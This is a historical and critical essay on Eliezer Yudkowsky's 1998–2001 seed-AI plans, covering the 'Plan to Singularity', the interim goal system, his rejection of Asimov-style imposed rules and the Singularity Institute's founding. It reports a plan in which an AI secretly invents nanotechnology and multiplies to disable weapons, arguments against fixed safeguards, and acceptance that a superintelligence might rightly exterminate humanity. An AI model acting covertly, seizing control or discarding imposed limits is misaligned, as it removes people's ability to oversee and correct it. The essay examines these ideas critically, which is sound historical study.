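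Hanson's 2008 post *Fund UberTool?* describes this kind of project. An imaginary company asks for millions to push a set of tools through a "mutual improvement storm", in which each tool helps improve the others. Hanson counted at most three such storms in history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. The company keeps its main improvements to itself, whereas Yudkowsky planned to give his away. But Flare and Aicore were supposed to improve each other in the same way, and Yudkowsky also expected the process to fall short of a runaway.

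### Clemmensen's self-optimizing compiler

An ordinary compiler translates human-readable code into machine code, but Yudkowsky expected his AI to translate in both directions. It would turn old programs in any language, or even machine code, into commented Flare, then turn Flare into machine code that ran as fast as anything a person could write. An AI that could do this would understand its whole program, since it could always examine the copy in the computer's memory. It could also rewrite existing software for chips with a thousand small processors, which he thought manufacturers avoided because nobody knew how to program them. He hoped this would lead to much bigger supercomputers but didn't rely on it.

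Yudkowsky credited the self-optimizing compiler to Dan Clemmensen. Clemmensen's *Paths to the Singularity* (1996) doesn't use the term but describes something similar. He expected software slightly better than the best human at technical invention to rewrite itself, "within a few hours at most", until it made the best possible use of every computer it could reach, probably the whole Internet. He therefore considered better software tools the most cost-effective way to bring the Singularity closer.

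Clemmensen had in mind a person and a computer working together. The person would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer would store, search and calculate. In May 1998 he gave a near-zero probability to a pure AI starting the runaway, because he thought it was harder to build than a collaboration. Yudkowsky kept the self-rewriting software but left out the person, so he needed another source of creativity.

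This is why Yudkowsky thought the compiler would not be enough. As in his 1998 design, an AI that could only optimise its own code would have the same ideas faster and then stall. Even Aicore Three, which could also use the pool's discoveries, would probably be "a superbly optimized design" with some new tricks, unable to do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation. He called such self-reference necessary but not sufficient. He thought a runaway also needed "a fundamental spark of creativity", though he acknowledged that Aicore Three might surprise him.

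Elisson was supposed to have that spark. Its programmers would explain every part of its design to it, including the reasoning, and give it the goal of thinking better. From there, Yudkowsky expected "only a short step up to self-invention". He argued that if searching all possible designs could in theory find an innovation, a self-modifying mind that understood searching should be able to find one in practice.

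That step may be longer than he thought. A design with only 300 yes-or-no choices has about 10^90 variants, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Elisson would have to use its understanding of the design to rule out almost all of them without examining them. The plan is no clearer than the 1998 text about how Elisson would do this, which is the ability that separates it from the compiler.

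### Transcendence

He called the final stage "Transcendence". It begins when a local copy of Elisson makes a major rewrite, shows "flashes of smartness", and runs up against the limits of its hardware. What happens next depends on where adequate hardware can be found:

- If the Singularity Institute already owns it, the project goes ahead.
- If someone rents it out, the Institute quietly hires it for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars.
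- If it doesn't exist yet, the researchers try the best machine available, go back to work when that fails, and try again when a much better supercomputer appears.

Earlier drafts had the final program running across the Internet. Yudkowsky dropped this idea because so public a project would invite protests and regulation.

Once it was intelligent enough, Elisson would take over the project and invent molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought it would probably become able to do both at about the same time. He wanted the Institute to have a laboratory in its basement so that Elisson would not need to rent one. It would contain a scanning tunnelling microscope (which can image and move single atoms), a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He expected full nanotechnology to take a couple of days, within a range of a couple of hours to a couple of weeks. Microscopic machines would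 then multiply in secret, probably for a few hours, until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots, after which nobody would have to die.

Yudkowsky had already raised this in October 1997, when he told Clemmensen that access to protein synthesis machines could cut the last step to considerably less than two weeks. Clemmensen had imagined a slower route, in which the new mind buys control of suitable companies and orders machine tools from them. He thought a human-level intelligence would need a few days to three weeks to do this.

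Yudkowsky admitted that he was no expert on nanotechnology and "could be totally off base". His estimate depends on how many experiments Elisson would need, because, as Max More had objected in 1998, even a fast mind has to wait for its results. A mind that could calculate in advance how every protein would behave might need very few experiments, but one that had to make a hundred batches and test each in turn would take as long as the chemistry took.

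He also described a "nightmare scenario" in which the Institute's board loses its nerve just before the final run, or insists on adding something like Asimov's laws. He wanted the engineers to keep control of decisions about the AI and to be free to leave with the source code and start another institute. He considered it enough that someone who understood the AI intimately was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal".

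### Cro-Magnons and Neanderthals

The plan has no stage in which people live alongside an AI of roughly human intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that he hoped and prayed there was very little chance of ending up with one, and that his 1998 model led to the same conclusion. If he was wrong, the Institute would "grit our teeth", announce the AI to the public, and hope for the best.

Yudkowsky repeated his 1998 argument that a mind which redesigns itself has no particular reason to level off where evolution left humans. The argument is reasonable, since people occupy only a narrow part of the range between a mouse and a mind far beyond ours, and it would be a coincidence if a program got stuck there. But the argument is equally consistent with a program getting stuck at the level of a mouse.

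He then offered evidence that progress would be fast near the human level. He called it a "historical fact" that Cro-Magnons, meaning us, are better computer programmers than Neanderthals. He inferred that programming ability jumps at about human intelligence, so a self-modifying AI would be improving rapidly as it passed that point.

No Neanderthal ever saw a computer, so history can't show whether one could have learned to program. Early Cro-Magnons wrote no programs either, because programming depends on writing, mathematics and electronics, which people took tens of thousands of years to develop. A fair test would be to raise a Neanderthal child in a modern city with the same schooling as everyone else, and nobody knows how well the child would do.

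If the child could never learn to program, that would show that a fairly small difference in brains can make an enormous difference to programming. Yudkowsky also has to show that better programming would produce a large enough gain in intelligence, and the Neanderthal example gives no evidence for that.

The argument also fits badly with his own design. The codic cortex, which neither Cro-Magnons nor Neanderthals had, was supposed to make the AI good at programming while it was still much worse than people at most other things. If the cortex worked, the AI's programming ability could jump while the AI was well below human level overall, and nothing special would have to happen near that level. The AI might still go straight past us, but the comparison with Neanderthals wouldn't explain why.

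### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was more likely than any other technology to wipe out the human race. He feared war more than an accident. He expected powerful organisations to develop the military uses as fast as they could, keep them from everyone else, and then turn to blackmail or attack. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that had helped prevent nuclear war, and that nanotechnological weapons lacked them. He expected such weapons to destroy the world unless someone intervened.

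To compare technologies, he used what he called "CRNS time", short for "Current Rate No Singularity". This is the date when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020 and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, at 2040. For nanotechnology he started from Drexler's prediction of 2015 and gave a range:

- a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020
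- a 65% chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015
- an even chance that it would arrive by 2012.

After reports of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the last date to 2010 or earlier.

At current rates, AI would lose the race by about ten years. Yudkowsky thought a determined effort could close that gap because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to speed up. He thought uploading had basically no chance of closing its thirty-year gap.

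His figures also show why he preferred 2005. If the range moves two years earlier with its midpoint, and the remaining 35% is split evenly between early and late arrival, nanotechnology has a 17.5% chance of arriving before 2005 and a 50% chance of arriving before 2010. A seed AI in 2010 would therefore have even odds of arriving before nanotechnology, while one in 2005 would have odds better than four to one.

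These odds look more precise than his knowledge justified. He wrote that he couldn't find an explanation of what stages nanotechnology would go through or how long the software for each would take. He also found it hard to imagine how governments would react, or how he would himself. These gaps leave the deadline very uncertain, though they don't make the danger unreal.

If nanotechnology came first, the top priority was to get some people into "survival stations" in space. But he thought the most effective preparation was to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance, for computers that only nanotechnology could build. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. He left open whether anyone could reach human intelligence that way.

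### A target date and a forecast

Yudkowsky called the plan an "interventionist timeline" and wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it". The year 2010 was therefore a deadline, not the date he thought most likely. He chose it because he wanted the Singularity to come before nanotechnology, whereas he had based his 1996 date of about 2025 on the speed of computers.

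The target date was when Yudkowsky needed to finish, and it is little guide to how long the work would take. He hoped to release Flare Zero within a year and to have Chrystalyn doing something impressive in two or three. He didn't expect a substantial number of users for at least four years, which made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". That left six years for everything else, from the complete language to Transcendence. He called all these times "wild guesses" and thought it pointless to schedule the later stages.

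In January 2002 Clemmensen explained that in 1996 he had predicted that the Singularity would happen within ten years. He called the resulting date of 2006 arbitrary, "a guess, but it is not completely ridiculous".

Yudkowsky called choosing between futures "navigation". A navigator judges an action by how much it changes the probability of each future, and by how good or bad those futures are. In one of his examples, the first action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity. For the second action, the chances are 20% and 45%. If, for illustration, the Singularity is worth 100 points, war −100 and everything else zero, the first action scores 20 and the second 25, so the second is better even though it makes the Singularity less likely. He admitted that he had never used the arithmetic and relied on rough comparisons.

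Navigation still needs forecasts. If nanotechnology was decades away, there was no race, and the case for aiming at 2010 largely disappeared.

Clemmensen had argued for haste without mentioning a race. He reasoned that if the superhuman mind turned out to be good, people it could have saved would die during any delay, and if it was going to be bad, delay would probably be futile. He thought trying to build a good one deliberately was equally futile, because someone else would build one first or the mind would ignore its builders' efforts. But he also warned that its first human collaborators would profoundly affect its nature, at least until it outgrew their ideas.

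Yudkowsky wanted careful work on the AI's goals, and he planned to put almost all the precautions needed for a real AI into Aicore Three. But he wrote that, with the world in such danger, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity. This assumes that nearly any Singularity would be better than waiting. His plan would put the AI in control of nanotechnology first rather than prevent its invention, since Elisson was supposed to invent it within days and use it in secret. If Elisson was as likely to kill everyone as the generals were, there would be no benefit in it getting nanotechnology before them.

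## The interim goal system, 1998 to 2000: letting the machine find its own purpose

*The Plan to Singularity* describes a seed AI that would improve itself until it "can decide what to do next". Yudkowsky deliberately left that decision to the machine. He thought that people had no reliable way to tell what is worth doing, that a much smarter mind might find out, and that programmers who fixed its goals in advance would only hinder it.

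### Insects and superintelligences

Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee what follows the Singularity is a problem for anyone who wants to choose a superintelligence's goals. A programmer who writes "make people happy" into a seed AI is predicting that the instruction will still guide the machine after it has rewritten itself many times, and will still mean something people would recognise. If the future after the Singularity is completely unknowable, nobody can make that prediction.

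By September 1998, in the debate between Finney and colleagues on the Extropians list, Vinge had weakened his claim, writing only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Others still compared people facing a superhuman mind to insects facing people, and concluded that trying to understand such a mind was hopeless.

Hal Finney thought this analogy proved less than it seemed to. Insects probably don't understand anything, so it is no surprise that they don't understand us. But their instincts contain a rough model of the world, and Finney thought that model worked reasonably well on humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and some people do try to catch them. Lice, fleas and roaches have thrived around humans without knowing what humans think. Likewise, people might be able to predict a few simple things about superhuman minds.

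Finney's argument is a good one against total unknowability, but it is less comforting than it sounds. Insects evolved their instincts over countless generations in which the badly adapted died, and people would have no such history with superintelligences. Such instincts are also limited, since a butterfly that avoids nets still can't foresee that someone will pave its meadow.

In "Singularity Analysis", Yudkowsky gave two reasons why the future would be hard to understand. The "complexity barrier" is that some processes are too big for a human brain to represent. The "simplicity barrier" is that most of human life depends on how things happened to work out on Earth, and a superintelligence could start again from nothing. Anyone arguing about life after the Singularity must therefore be able to explain the argument to "a blank-slate AI", which shares no human assumptions.

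He agreed with Finney on one point, that a superintelligence's behaviour towards people might follow simple rules, because the basic questions about humanity's fate seemed to have yes-or-no answers. He listed three: whether superintelligences would still need resources such as atoms, whether they would consider humans valuable, and if so, whether they would upgrade humans by force. A blank in the table means he did not specify an answer.

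| Need resources? | Value humans? | Upgrade by force? | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | | They die |
| Yes | Yes | | They become superintelligences or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient |
| | Yes | Yes | They become superintelligences |
| | Yes | No | They live in a simulated world until they grow up |
| No | No | | They probably get all the computing capacity they want, or keep their atoms and carry on |

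Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and wrote that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers. In 1996 he had been sure that superhuman minds would be ethical. He now admitted that he hadn't known what "ethical" meant, and hadn't realised that the ultimate good "could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms".

### Acting before the answer is known

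Yudkowsky thought he could do without the answers because he had a method for acting while ignorant of them. The method goes back to a post of 14 December 1996, in which he imagined a perfect reasoner that initially gives no goal any value and asked whether it would ever arrive at a goal worth pursuing. He answered that it would arrive at one or more, because it could at least try to find out what the ultimate goal is. He called this the "Interim Meaning of Life".

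The 1998 design turned this into the interim goal system. In February 1999, after Bostrom had reacted to the idea with "What?!?", Yudkowsky sketched the derivation for him. With the last step filled in from "Singularity Analysis", it goes like this:

1. Either at least one goal has a value other than zero, or every goal has a value of zero. The AI doesn't know how likely each possibility is.
2. If every goal has a value of zero, all choices are equally good, so this possibility gives the AI no reason to prefer one action to another.
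3. The AI can therefore act as if some goal, G, has value. It doesn't have to believe that G exists.
4. The AI doesn't know what G is, but it can reason about goals in general. For example, thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, so the AI should think about G.
5. Once the AI is intelligent enough to know G, it drops its interim goals and pursues G.

Steps 2 and 3 are easier to check in symbols. Let *p* be the probability that something has value, and let V(a) and V(b) be the values of two actions if it does. The difference between their expected values is

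p × [V(a) − V(b)] + (1 − p) × 0

The second term is always zero. The size of *p* changes how much is at stake but not which action is better, so the AI makes the same choice whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.001. Yudkowsky gave a "moderate probability" to superintelligences concluding that life is meaningless and ceasing to act. He didn't worry about this because the possibility dropped out of the calculation as long as it wasn't certain.

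In the usual version, the AI next concludes that it should become a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would be better able to deal with G than it is now. Yudkowsky drew the same conclusion for himself. In December 1998 he wrote that his "root supergoal, the Singularity" came from a minimal chain of logic, and he challenged anyone to produce a shorter one that didn't assume its conclusion.

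### No Asimov laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. The table of contents that Yudkowsky posted for *Coding a Transhuman AI* lists a section called "The Prime Directive", subtitled "No Asimov Laws". The section's rule was never to allow "arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals" into the AI. He called an imposed rule like Asimov's a "coercion".

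Damien Broderick told Yudkowsky to calm down, saying that nobody had ever taken Asimov's three laws seriously, least of all Asimov, who used them to generate stories. Yudkowsky replied on 11 September 1998 by citing a passage in which Asimov recalled AI workers telling him that the laws would be a good guide. Yudkowsky also worried about venture capitalists, marketers and managers. Broderick recommended John Sladek's comic novels about robots that escape their restraints, but Yudkowsky thought readers would only conclude that robots need more restraints, when it was the restraints that would drive a robot insane. He warned that an AI built to be irrational "will become irrational in a way we don't expect".

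He had two main reasons for expecting this. The first was that the AI would produce its own version of any goal it received. Suppose its programmers add "make humans happy", along with enough knowledge to say what humans and happiness are. The AI knows that its programmers wanted this, which is evidence about what might be worth doing. So it works out an interim goal of making humans happy, almost certainly with slightly different priorities. It now has two versions of the goal, which will sometimes conflict, and it can't question the imposed one. Programmers could defend the interim goal by explaining it better, but they would have to defend the imposed one with special code, then write more code to protect that code.

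His other reason was that imposed goals would not last. An AI that keeps changing its architecture has many chances to lose a goal, and if the goal has no justification, nothing will restore it. Yudkowsky gave an 85% chance that beyond some level of intelligence, justified goals were certain to win. He thought it was wishful thinking for people to expect that they would still enjoy chocolate once they were superintelligent.

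Broderick also asked how a limited mortal could know in advance what another mind would regard as arbitrary or illogical. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't said the Prime Directive was achievable, only that people should try to follow it and never break it deliberately. He then proposed a new wording that began "No damn coercions and no damn lies". Under this version, programmers should triple-check the reasoning about goals and make sure the AI knew it was fallible, but otherwise let it make up its own mind.

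The new wording doesn't answer Broderick's question, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a coercion. Two days later, for example, Michael Lorrey proposed telling the AI to choose whatever best served its own long-term rational self-interest. Lorrey thought this left the AI as free as possible and, if libertarian theory was right, would also lead it to respect others. Yudkowsky called this "exactly wrong", because it imposed Lorrey's own moral prejudices on the AI. He allowed that an AI might arrive at the same goal independently, but only as a rule of thumb that it could override. He would not impose any basic rule, "not even to serve the truth". When Lorrey protested that an AI must have at least one primary goal, Yudkowsky replied that the programmer didn't have to force it on the machine.

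### A good with an unknown sign

The derivation shows that an AI should ignore the case where nothing matters, but it gives much less guidance on what to do if something does matter. In Yudkowsky's notation, the value of G is then unknown and not equal to zero, so it could be negative. If an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its expected value is zero and the AI has no reason to take it.

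Finding out first still helps, because an AI that learns whether the action is good or bad can take it only if it is good, for an expected value of 5. This is the best part of the argument, since it makes inquiry a sensible goal under many different theories of value.

But if a superintelligence kills everyone on the way to discovering that human lives have value, it will be too late to act on the answer. An AI would have to weigh the value of knowing sooner against the risk of destroying what it is trying to identify. The derivation gives it no way to do this until it has at least some idea of which things might have value.

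Yudkowsky also acknowledged that there might be more than one ultimate good, and that superintelligences might develop in irrevocably different directions and block each other's efforts. He rated this "very slightly plausible". If it happened, the first machine's conclusion about the ultimate good could depend on the direction it started in, which its programmers would have influenced whether they meant to or not.

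### When an answer would be bad for people

Yudkowsky accepted that the answer might mean human extinction. In a message that Paul Hughes quoted on 6 December 1998, Yudkowsky denied ever proposing to exterminate humanity himself. He had said only that "extermination may be the ethically correct thing to do". He would defer to superintelligence on this and would not change his mind even if he knew that everyone would die.

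Yudkowsky had argued that people who put their own survival first were embracing "genetic puppet strings", since that goal came from evolution. Hughes (1998) rejected this argument in *Singularity of another kind*, replying that evolution had also produced the brain Yudkowsky reasoned with, so his logic was no less arbitrary. Hughes was more certain of his own awareness than of anything else, and he chose to preserve it. Yudkowsky answered that he too was more confident of his own self-awareness than of his reasoning about the Singularity, but he didn't see how this gave it a higher moral value.

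About two years earlier, Yudkowsky had told another correspondent that he didn't care whether reason came from evolution or God, only whether it was true. That is a good reply to Hughes about logic, but it weakens the remark about puppet strings, because if evolution can produce true beliefs, it can also produce goals worth having.

Hughes's position also exposes a gap in the algebra. Yudkowsky gave every action a value of zero if there is no external answer about what is worth doing. But people would still care whether they lived. Let W(a) and W(b) be how much they want each outcome in that case. The comparison becomes

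p × [V(a) − V(b)] + (1 − p) × [W(a) − W(b)]

The choice now depends on *p*. Suppose that handing the future to a superintelligence is worth 10 more than waiting if there is an external answer, and 10 less if there isn't, because people die for nothing. Handing it over is better only if *p* is above one half. Yudkowsky could reply that human wants don't count unless something external makes them count, but Hughes denied this. The derivation can't settle the disagreement because it assigns those wants zero value at the start.

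Bostrom also rejected the argument's premise that nobody knows what the objective morality is. Yudkowsky defended the premise by saying he had yet to observe a rational debate in which even one side was absolutely convinced. Bostrom said that he had often rationally debated positions he thought he knew were correct, and that he could know something without being 100% certain of it. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that his premise was a claim about human nature, and wrote, "Perhaps you're right, but I prefer to play it safe."

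If Bostrom is right, people already know some moral truths well enough to build on them. Along these lines, he proposed in February 1999 that the machine start with respect for human rights as a fundamental value. It would be free to think about morality, and once people considered it intelligent enough not to make stupid mistakes, it would also control its own motivations. If there was an objective morality, the machine could discover it and change its values.

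Yudkowsky said he would be happy with Bostrom's version as a rational outcome of the debate. He would have been a lot happier if the programmers had produced the same goals by choosing what the AI knew, because he feared that a conflict between imposed and interim goals might drive it insane. Unlike the interim goal system, Bostrom's version has the machine respect human rights even if there is no objective morality to find. But a machine that cares about human rights has a reason not to adopt a morality that ignores them, even an objective one.

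### Why a machine would care

A machine that discovered an ultimate good would also need a motive to act on it. In September 1998 Rob Harris, a member of the list, argued that an AI does nothing by itself unless someone programs it to want something. Yudkowsky agreed enthusiastically and added that an AI without programmed desires would not even think. It needed at least one goal from the start, because otherwise it "won't have the will to reason it out". He required that the AI be able to justify this goal, reconsider it, and have come up with it by itself.

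Five months later he told Bostrom that the AI would arrive at its goals "without any initial goals whatsoever". The two statements are hard to reconcile. A commenter on a LessWrong post, *Real meaning of life has been found*, asked why a system without goals would carry out the calculation. The commenter added that a system that already had a goal would have no reason to switch just because it discovered that a different one existed. A chess program could contain a flawless proof that music is valuable and still only play chess. The interim goal system works only if programmers build the AI so that its conclusions about value change what it does. That may be a good choice, but it amounts to the programmers giving the AI a goal, which is to pursue whatever is valuable.

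Yudkowsky also had to explain how a superintelligence would recognise the answer. In a passage that Dan Fabulich (1998) quoted, he wrote that people have no way to test the value of any choice by experiment: "We have no perceptions." He didn't know how to get past this, thought human minds probably couldn't, and concluded that it was "time to step beyond". Fabulich accepted that a mind has to judge any new system of thought by its current one, but he wanted to know why superintelligences wouldn't be bound by the same rule.

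Greater intelligence helps answer a question when there is some way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Yudkowsky came to a similar view in a later essay, *Could Anything Be Right?*, where he asked what the word "should" can mean to someone who knows nothing about morality, not even how to learn about it. He also gave up moral internalism, the idea that moral truths motivate whoever learns them. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes a list of Yudkowsky's later views, in which he states that moral internalism is false and that "AIs are not automatically nice".

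### Goals that survive a redesign

Yudkowsky was interested in whether an AI kept its goals. In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared two imaginary machines that differed only in how they got their goals. The one he named after Bostrom had "maximize joy" as an instruction with no reason attached. The one he named after himself had an interim goal system. Both had precautions such as "Don't harm humans", but only the Yudkowsky machine had reasons for them.

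At first both machines make practically the same choices. Then each redesigns its goal system. Yudkowsky had realised that day that this would probably be one of the first things an AI would replace. He had come to see a goal as a shortcut, stored reasoning that saves an AI from working everything out again for each decision. A smarter AI would replace these shortcuts with something more flexible.

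Yudkowsky's machine could translate its goals into the new system because it knew the reasoning behind them. If it failed to think ahead, it would lose its goals and shut down. Bostrom's machine might drop "maximize joy" after deciding it was left over from a bad way of storing decisions. If other imposed rules kept it running, it might then assemble new goals from whatever it happened to know, and "Lord knows" what it would do.

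The comparison is not quite fair, since Bostrom might well have explained to his machine why joy mattered. Yudkowsky admitted that if either of them had done his job properly, the AI would have "screamed for advice" before touching its goals. But he was right that a program can lose a goal through an innocent improvement to its design. He also admitted he had been "flat wrong" to expect an AI to keep a goal system well into superintelligence. In *Summary*, a follow-up sent half an hour later, Yudkowsky (1999) advised anyone who wanted goals to "stick around long enough to matter" to stop thinking of them as arbitrary.

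For Yudkowsky, "long enough" meant until superintelligence. On 25 March 1999, he posted part of an unpublished section of *Coding a Transhuman AI* with precautions for an AI that might still make mistakes. He wrote that a human should look over any change to the goal system, because a small error there could grow and the AI "won't want to change it back". The AI should keep all its precautions for as long as it could, and should not even try to imagine conditions for dropping them. If it had a rule that allowed it to harm people once it was superintelligent, it might wrongly conclude that it already was. He compared this to a paranoid schizophrenic who believes himself to be superintelligent.

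Yudkowsky had adopted the same restriction himself. No experience would persuade him to kill everyone for their atoms, because the danger of being wrongly persuaded outweighed any benefit of being right. But the restriction was supposed to stop applying under superintelligence, when its justification would become "obviously false". The AI would keep a rule such as "Don't harm humans" for exactly as long as it accepted the reasons for it. This made the rule more likely to survive a change of architecture, but nothing would protect people if the finished machine disagreed with those reasons.

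### From "let 'em loose" to Friendly AI

On the last day of 1996, Yudkowsky summed up his policy on AIs as "program 'em right, give 'em ethics instead of emotion, and let 'em loose." He kept much of this attitude for the next three years. In July 1999 he still called Asimov's laws "a really, really bad idea". In the message of 24 November in which he defined a seed AI, he wrote that he certainly wasn't worrying about one becoming humanity's nemesis.

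He probably didn't mean by this that people would survive. He had told Harris the year before that the urges to rebel and dominate come from evolution and don't appear in a machine unless someone programs them in, so he had no reason to fear a hostile AI. In his view, an AI that killed people because it had discovered that killing them was right would not have been their enemy.

Yudkowsky still held the main idea in the texts he published or revised around 2000. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he announced on New Year's Day, he treated adding anything like Asimov's laws as part of a nightmare. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), updated in 2000, he gave humanity's role as "to become or create our successors" and looked forward to seeing "the ultimate ends of existence". He also asked there whether an AI with a blank-slate goal system can reason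 its way to any goals, and answered "Yes." The update may have left these passages unchanged, so they are weaker evidence of his views in 2000 than a new statement would be.

After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky declared much of *The Plan to Singularity* obsolete, but he did not list among the obsolete parts the idea that the AI would decide what to do next. By June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI* had replaced the interim goal system with a design for a benevolent machine. Yudkowsky therefore changed his mind between the 2000 revision of the FAQ and June 2001.

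## The Singularity Institute's founding papers (2000 to 2001)

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence as a nonprofit in Georgia on 27 July 2000. Yudkowsky was twenty, and the Atkinses provided funding. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the organisation's later name), the institute stated its purpose on its tax form as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe an AI designed to be benevolent and to stay that way.

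This form covers 2000, but organisations normally fill in such forms after the year ends, so it is weak evidence that the founders already wanted a Friendly AI in July. Only seven months earlier, Yudkowsky had published a plan that let the machine decide its own purpose.

The Singularity Institute described its work more fully when it became a tax-exempt charity, which Timelines dates to 8 April 2001. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, carried the announcement in its post *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The Singularity Institute was analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. Although it later became known for warning against superhuman AI, its long-term purpose at the time was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would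 become the first transhuman AI.

### From an industry to a private team

On 1 September 2000, five weeks after founding the institute, Yudkowsky marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete. In a note added to the plan, he wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute didn't currently intend to develop its AI as open source. He had compressed the whole technological timeline into "three stages of a seed AI designed by a private research team". He explained that he now understood seed AI better, so building one might take fewer resources than he had thought.

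In the original plan, Yudkowsky had argued that a project working alone would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and rudimentary tools. Open source would bring in people to test and debug the code, and each brilliant idea would attract more programmers instead of using up the ones he had. He still expected a small institute to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people, who could probably reach the Singularity "given unlimited time", though they might not do so by 2005 or 2010. So in September 2000 he mainly changed his estimate of how much work a small team would have to do before nanotechnology arrived.

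His new estimate came from a theory that nobody had tested by building a seed AI. A better theory can make a task smaller, for example by showing that two problems have the same solution. But programmers often discover missing parts only when they try to build something. Yudkowsky (2002) later gave a more cautious rule in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, writing that in AI one should assume "the problem is always harder and deeper than it looks", even after taking the rule into account.

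The change also meant losing the many small improvements that outside companies were supposed to contribute. A private team would have to make them itself or build an AI that could.

The institute kept Flare, the new programming language, and formally began developing it on 23 July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin. By August, Yudkowsky was calling it a necessary tool and insisting that "the AI doesn't take its shape from Flare."

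### General intelligence first

*Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* set out the theory behind the new strategy. Yudkowsky "rushed out" the paper on 18 May 2000, in time for a Foresight Institute gathering. In his announcement he called it "only the beginning", though he considered the finished sections complete. His summary for the Foresight Institute covered general intelligence first, then the problems particular to an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. Version 2.2.0 followed in September, and by August 2001 he was referring readers to a successor, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (GISAI).

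In 1998 Yudkowsky had started from specialised modules and distrusted talk of "general reasoning". He now wanted a mind with all the essential parts, however weak, that could then help build a better one. He explained why most fully in the 2002 paper, which treats intelligence as a "supersystem" of interdependent parts on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

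He argued there that evolution can't plan such a system in advance, because each new part has to be useful as soon as it appears. Suppose an eye needs five independent genes, each present in 20% of the population. Only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye, so natural selection has little chance to favour the combination. A human designer can plan all five parts and install them together. An AI could therefore begin as "a complete but imbecilic mind", and any intelligence it had would help build the rest.

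This gives another reason to expect self-improvement to start below human level. But a complete mind can be too weak to help with its own design. A toddler, for example, has all the parts of a human mind but can't help a neuroscientist. The AI's intelligence becomes useful only when it can do some of the work better or more cheaply than its programmers.

Matt Gingell, a member of the Extropians list, had only skimmed the new version. He called it a significant improvement but thought Yudkowsky was still asking too much of the initial program. He wrote that the right starting point was "a burbling infant". In his view, programmers should connect a powerful learning system to raw pixels, rather than write a data structure for objects, and let it discover objects, cause and effect, and the link between moving a limb and feeling it move.

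Gingell's approach would save the programmers a lot of work at the start, but it could make self-redesign harder. When people write a part by hand, they can include an explanation of why it works, which a seed AI could read. A system that had formed its own representations from pixels would first have to work out what they meant.

### Faster code and better design

In 1998 Yudkowsky had already distinguished a system that enhances itself from one that merely optimises itself. For an AI, enhancement means having a better program, while optimisation means running the same program faster.

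Suppose a program plays tic-tac-toe by looking one move ahead. If it makes its code a hundred times faster, it still chooses the same moves. To play better, it could look further ahead or acquire the idea of a fork, a move that creates two threats at once. An optimising compiler wouldn't make either change.

Hal Finney raised this problem in May 2000. He doubted that the codic cortex, Yudkowsky's proposed module for perceiving code, could do more than "strictly localized parsing and improvement", which existing tools already did. Anything further would require a deep understanding of the code's purpose, which he didn't think "an unintelligent brain fragment" could have.

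Dan Fabulich replied that such a fragment could do part of the work but would need the rest of the brain to give it something to do. Finney then asked again how powerful and intelligent it was supposed to be, saying the document wasn't very clear. Billy Brown, another list member, found none of the answers very informative and offered his own. He wrote that without a codic cortex, an AI would program as people do, using conscious thought for every step and losing information at each level between the visible code and what the machine does.

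These replies rely on the rest of the AI's mind to solve the hardest part of Finney's problem, so the AI would need a fair amount of general intelligence before it could do more than optimise code.

Eugene Leitl pointed to a way of improving designs without understanding them. Programs that imitate evolution had designed circuits for reconfigurable chips by trying variations and keeping the ones that worked. These circuits were opaque, but much more compact than human designs for the same tasks. Leitl acknowledged that the method did not yet scale to highly complex tasks, so it could not yet replace an AI that understood its own architecture.

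Yudkowsky gave both kinds of self-modification a place in a message of 5 August 2001 to SL4, a mailing list on superintelligence and other far-reaching technologies. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, divided the work into three stages:

1. The programmers try to reach general intelligence. Meanwhile, the AI modifies itself unintelligently, with heuristics that improve other heuristics, as Eurisko's did.
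2. The AI uses its general intelligence to understand and modify its own design. It also makes "the drop into machine code", replacing its Flare program with machine code it has created itself.
3. The AI's skills, especially in design, rise to human levels, or it gets more computing power, until it reaches the Singularity.

These may be the three stages he had in mind in September 2000, but he didn't name them in his note on the old plan.

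### A single choreographed thought

The first milestone was for the parts of the AI to work in isolation. The second was for them all to work together to create "a single choreographed thought".

Yudkowsky called a thought "choreographed" when the programmers decide in advance what it will be. They choose the symbols and the structure that combines them, then debug the system until it produces that thought. The machinery has to be general, with no code written just for the demonstration. A choreographed thought would show that the parts work together, but it would be little evidence of the AI's intelligence, because the programmers would already have done the thinking.

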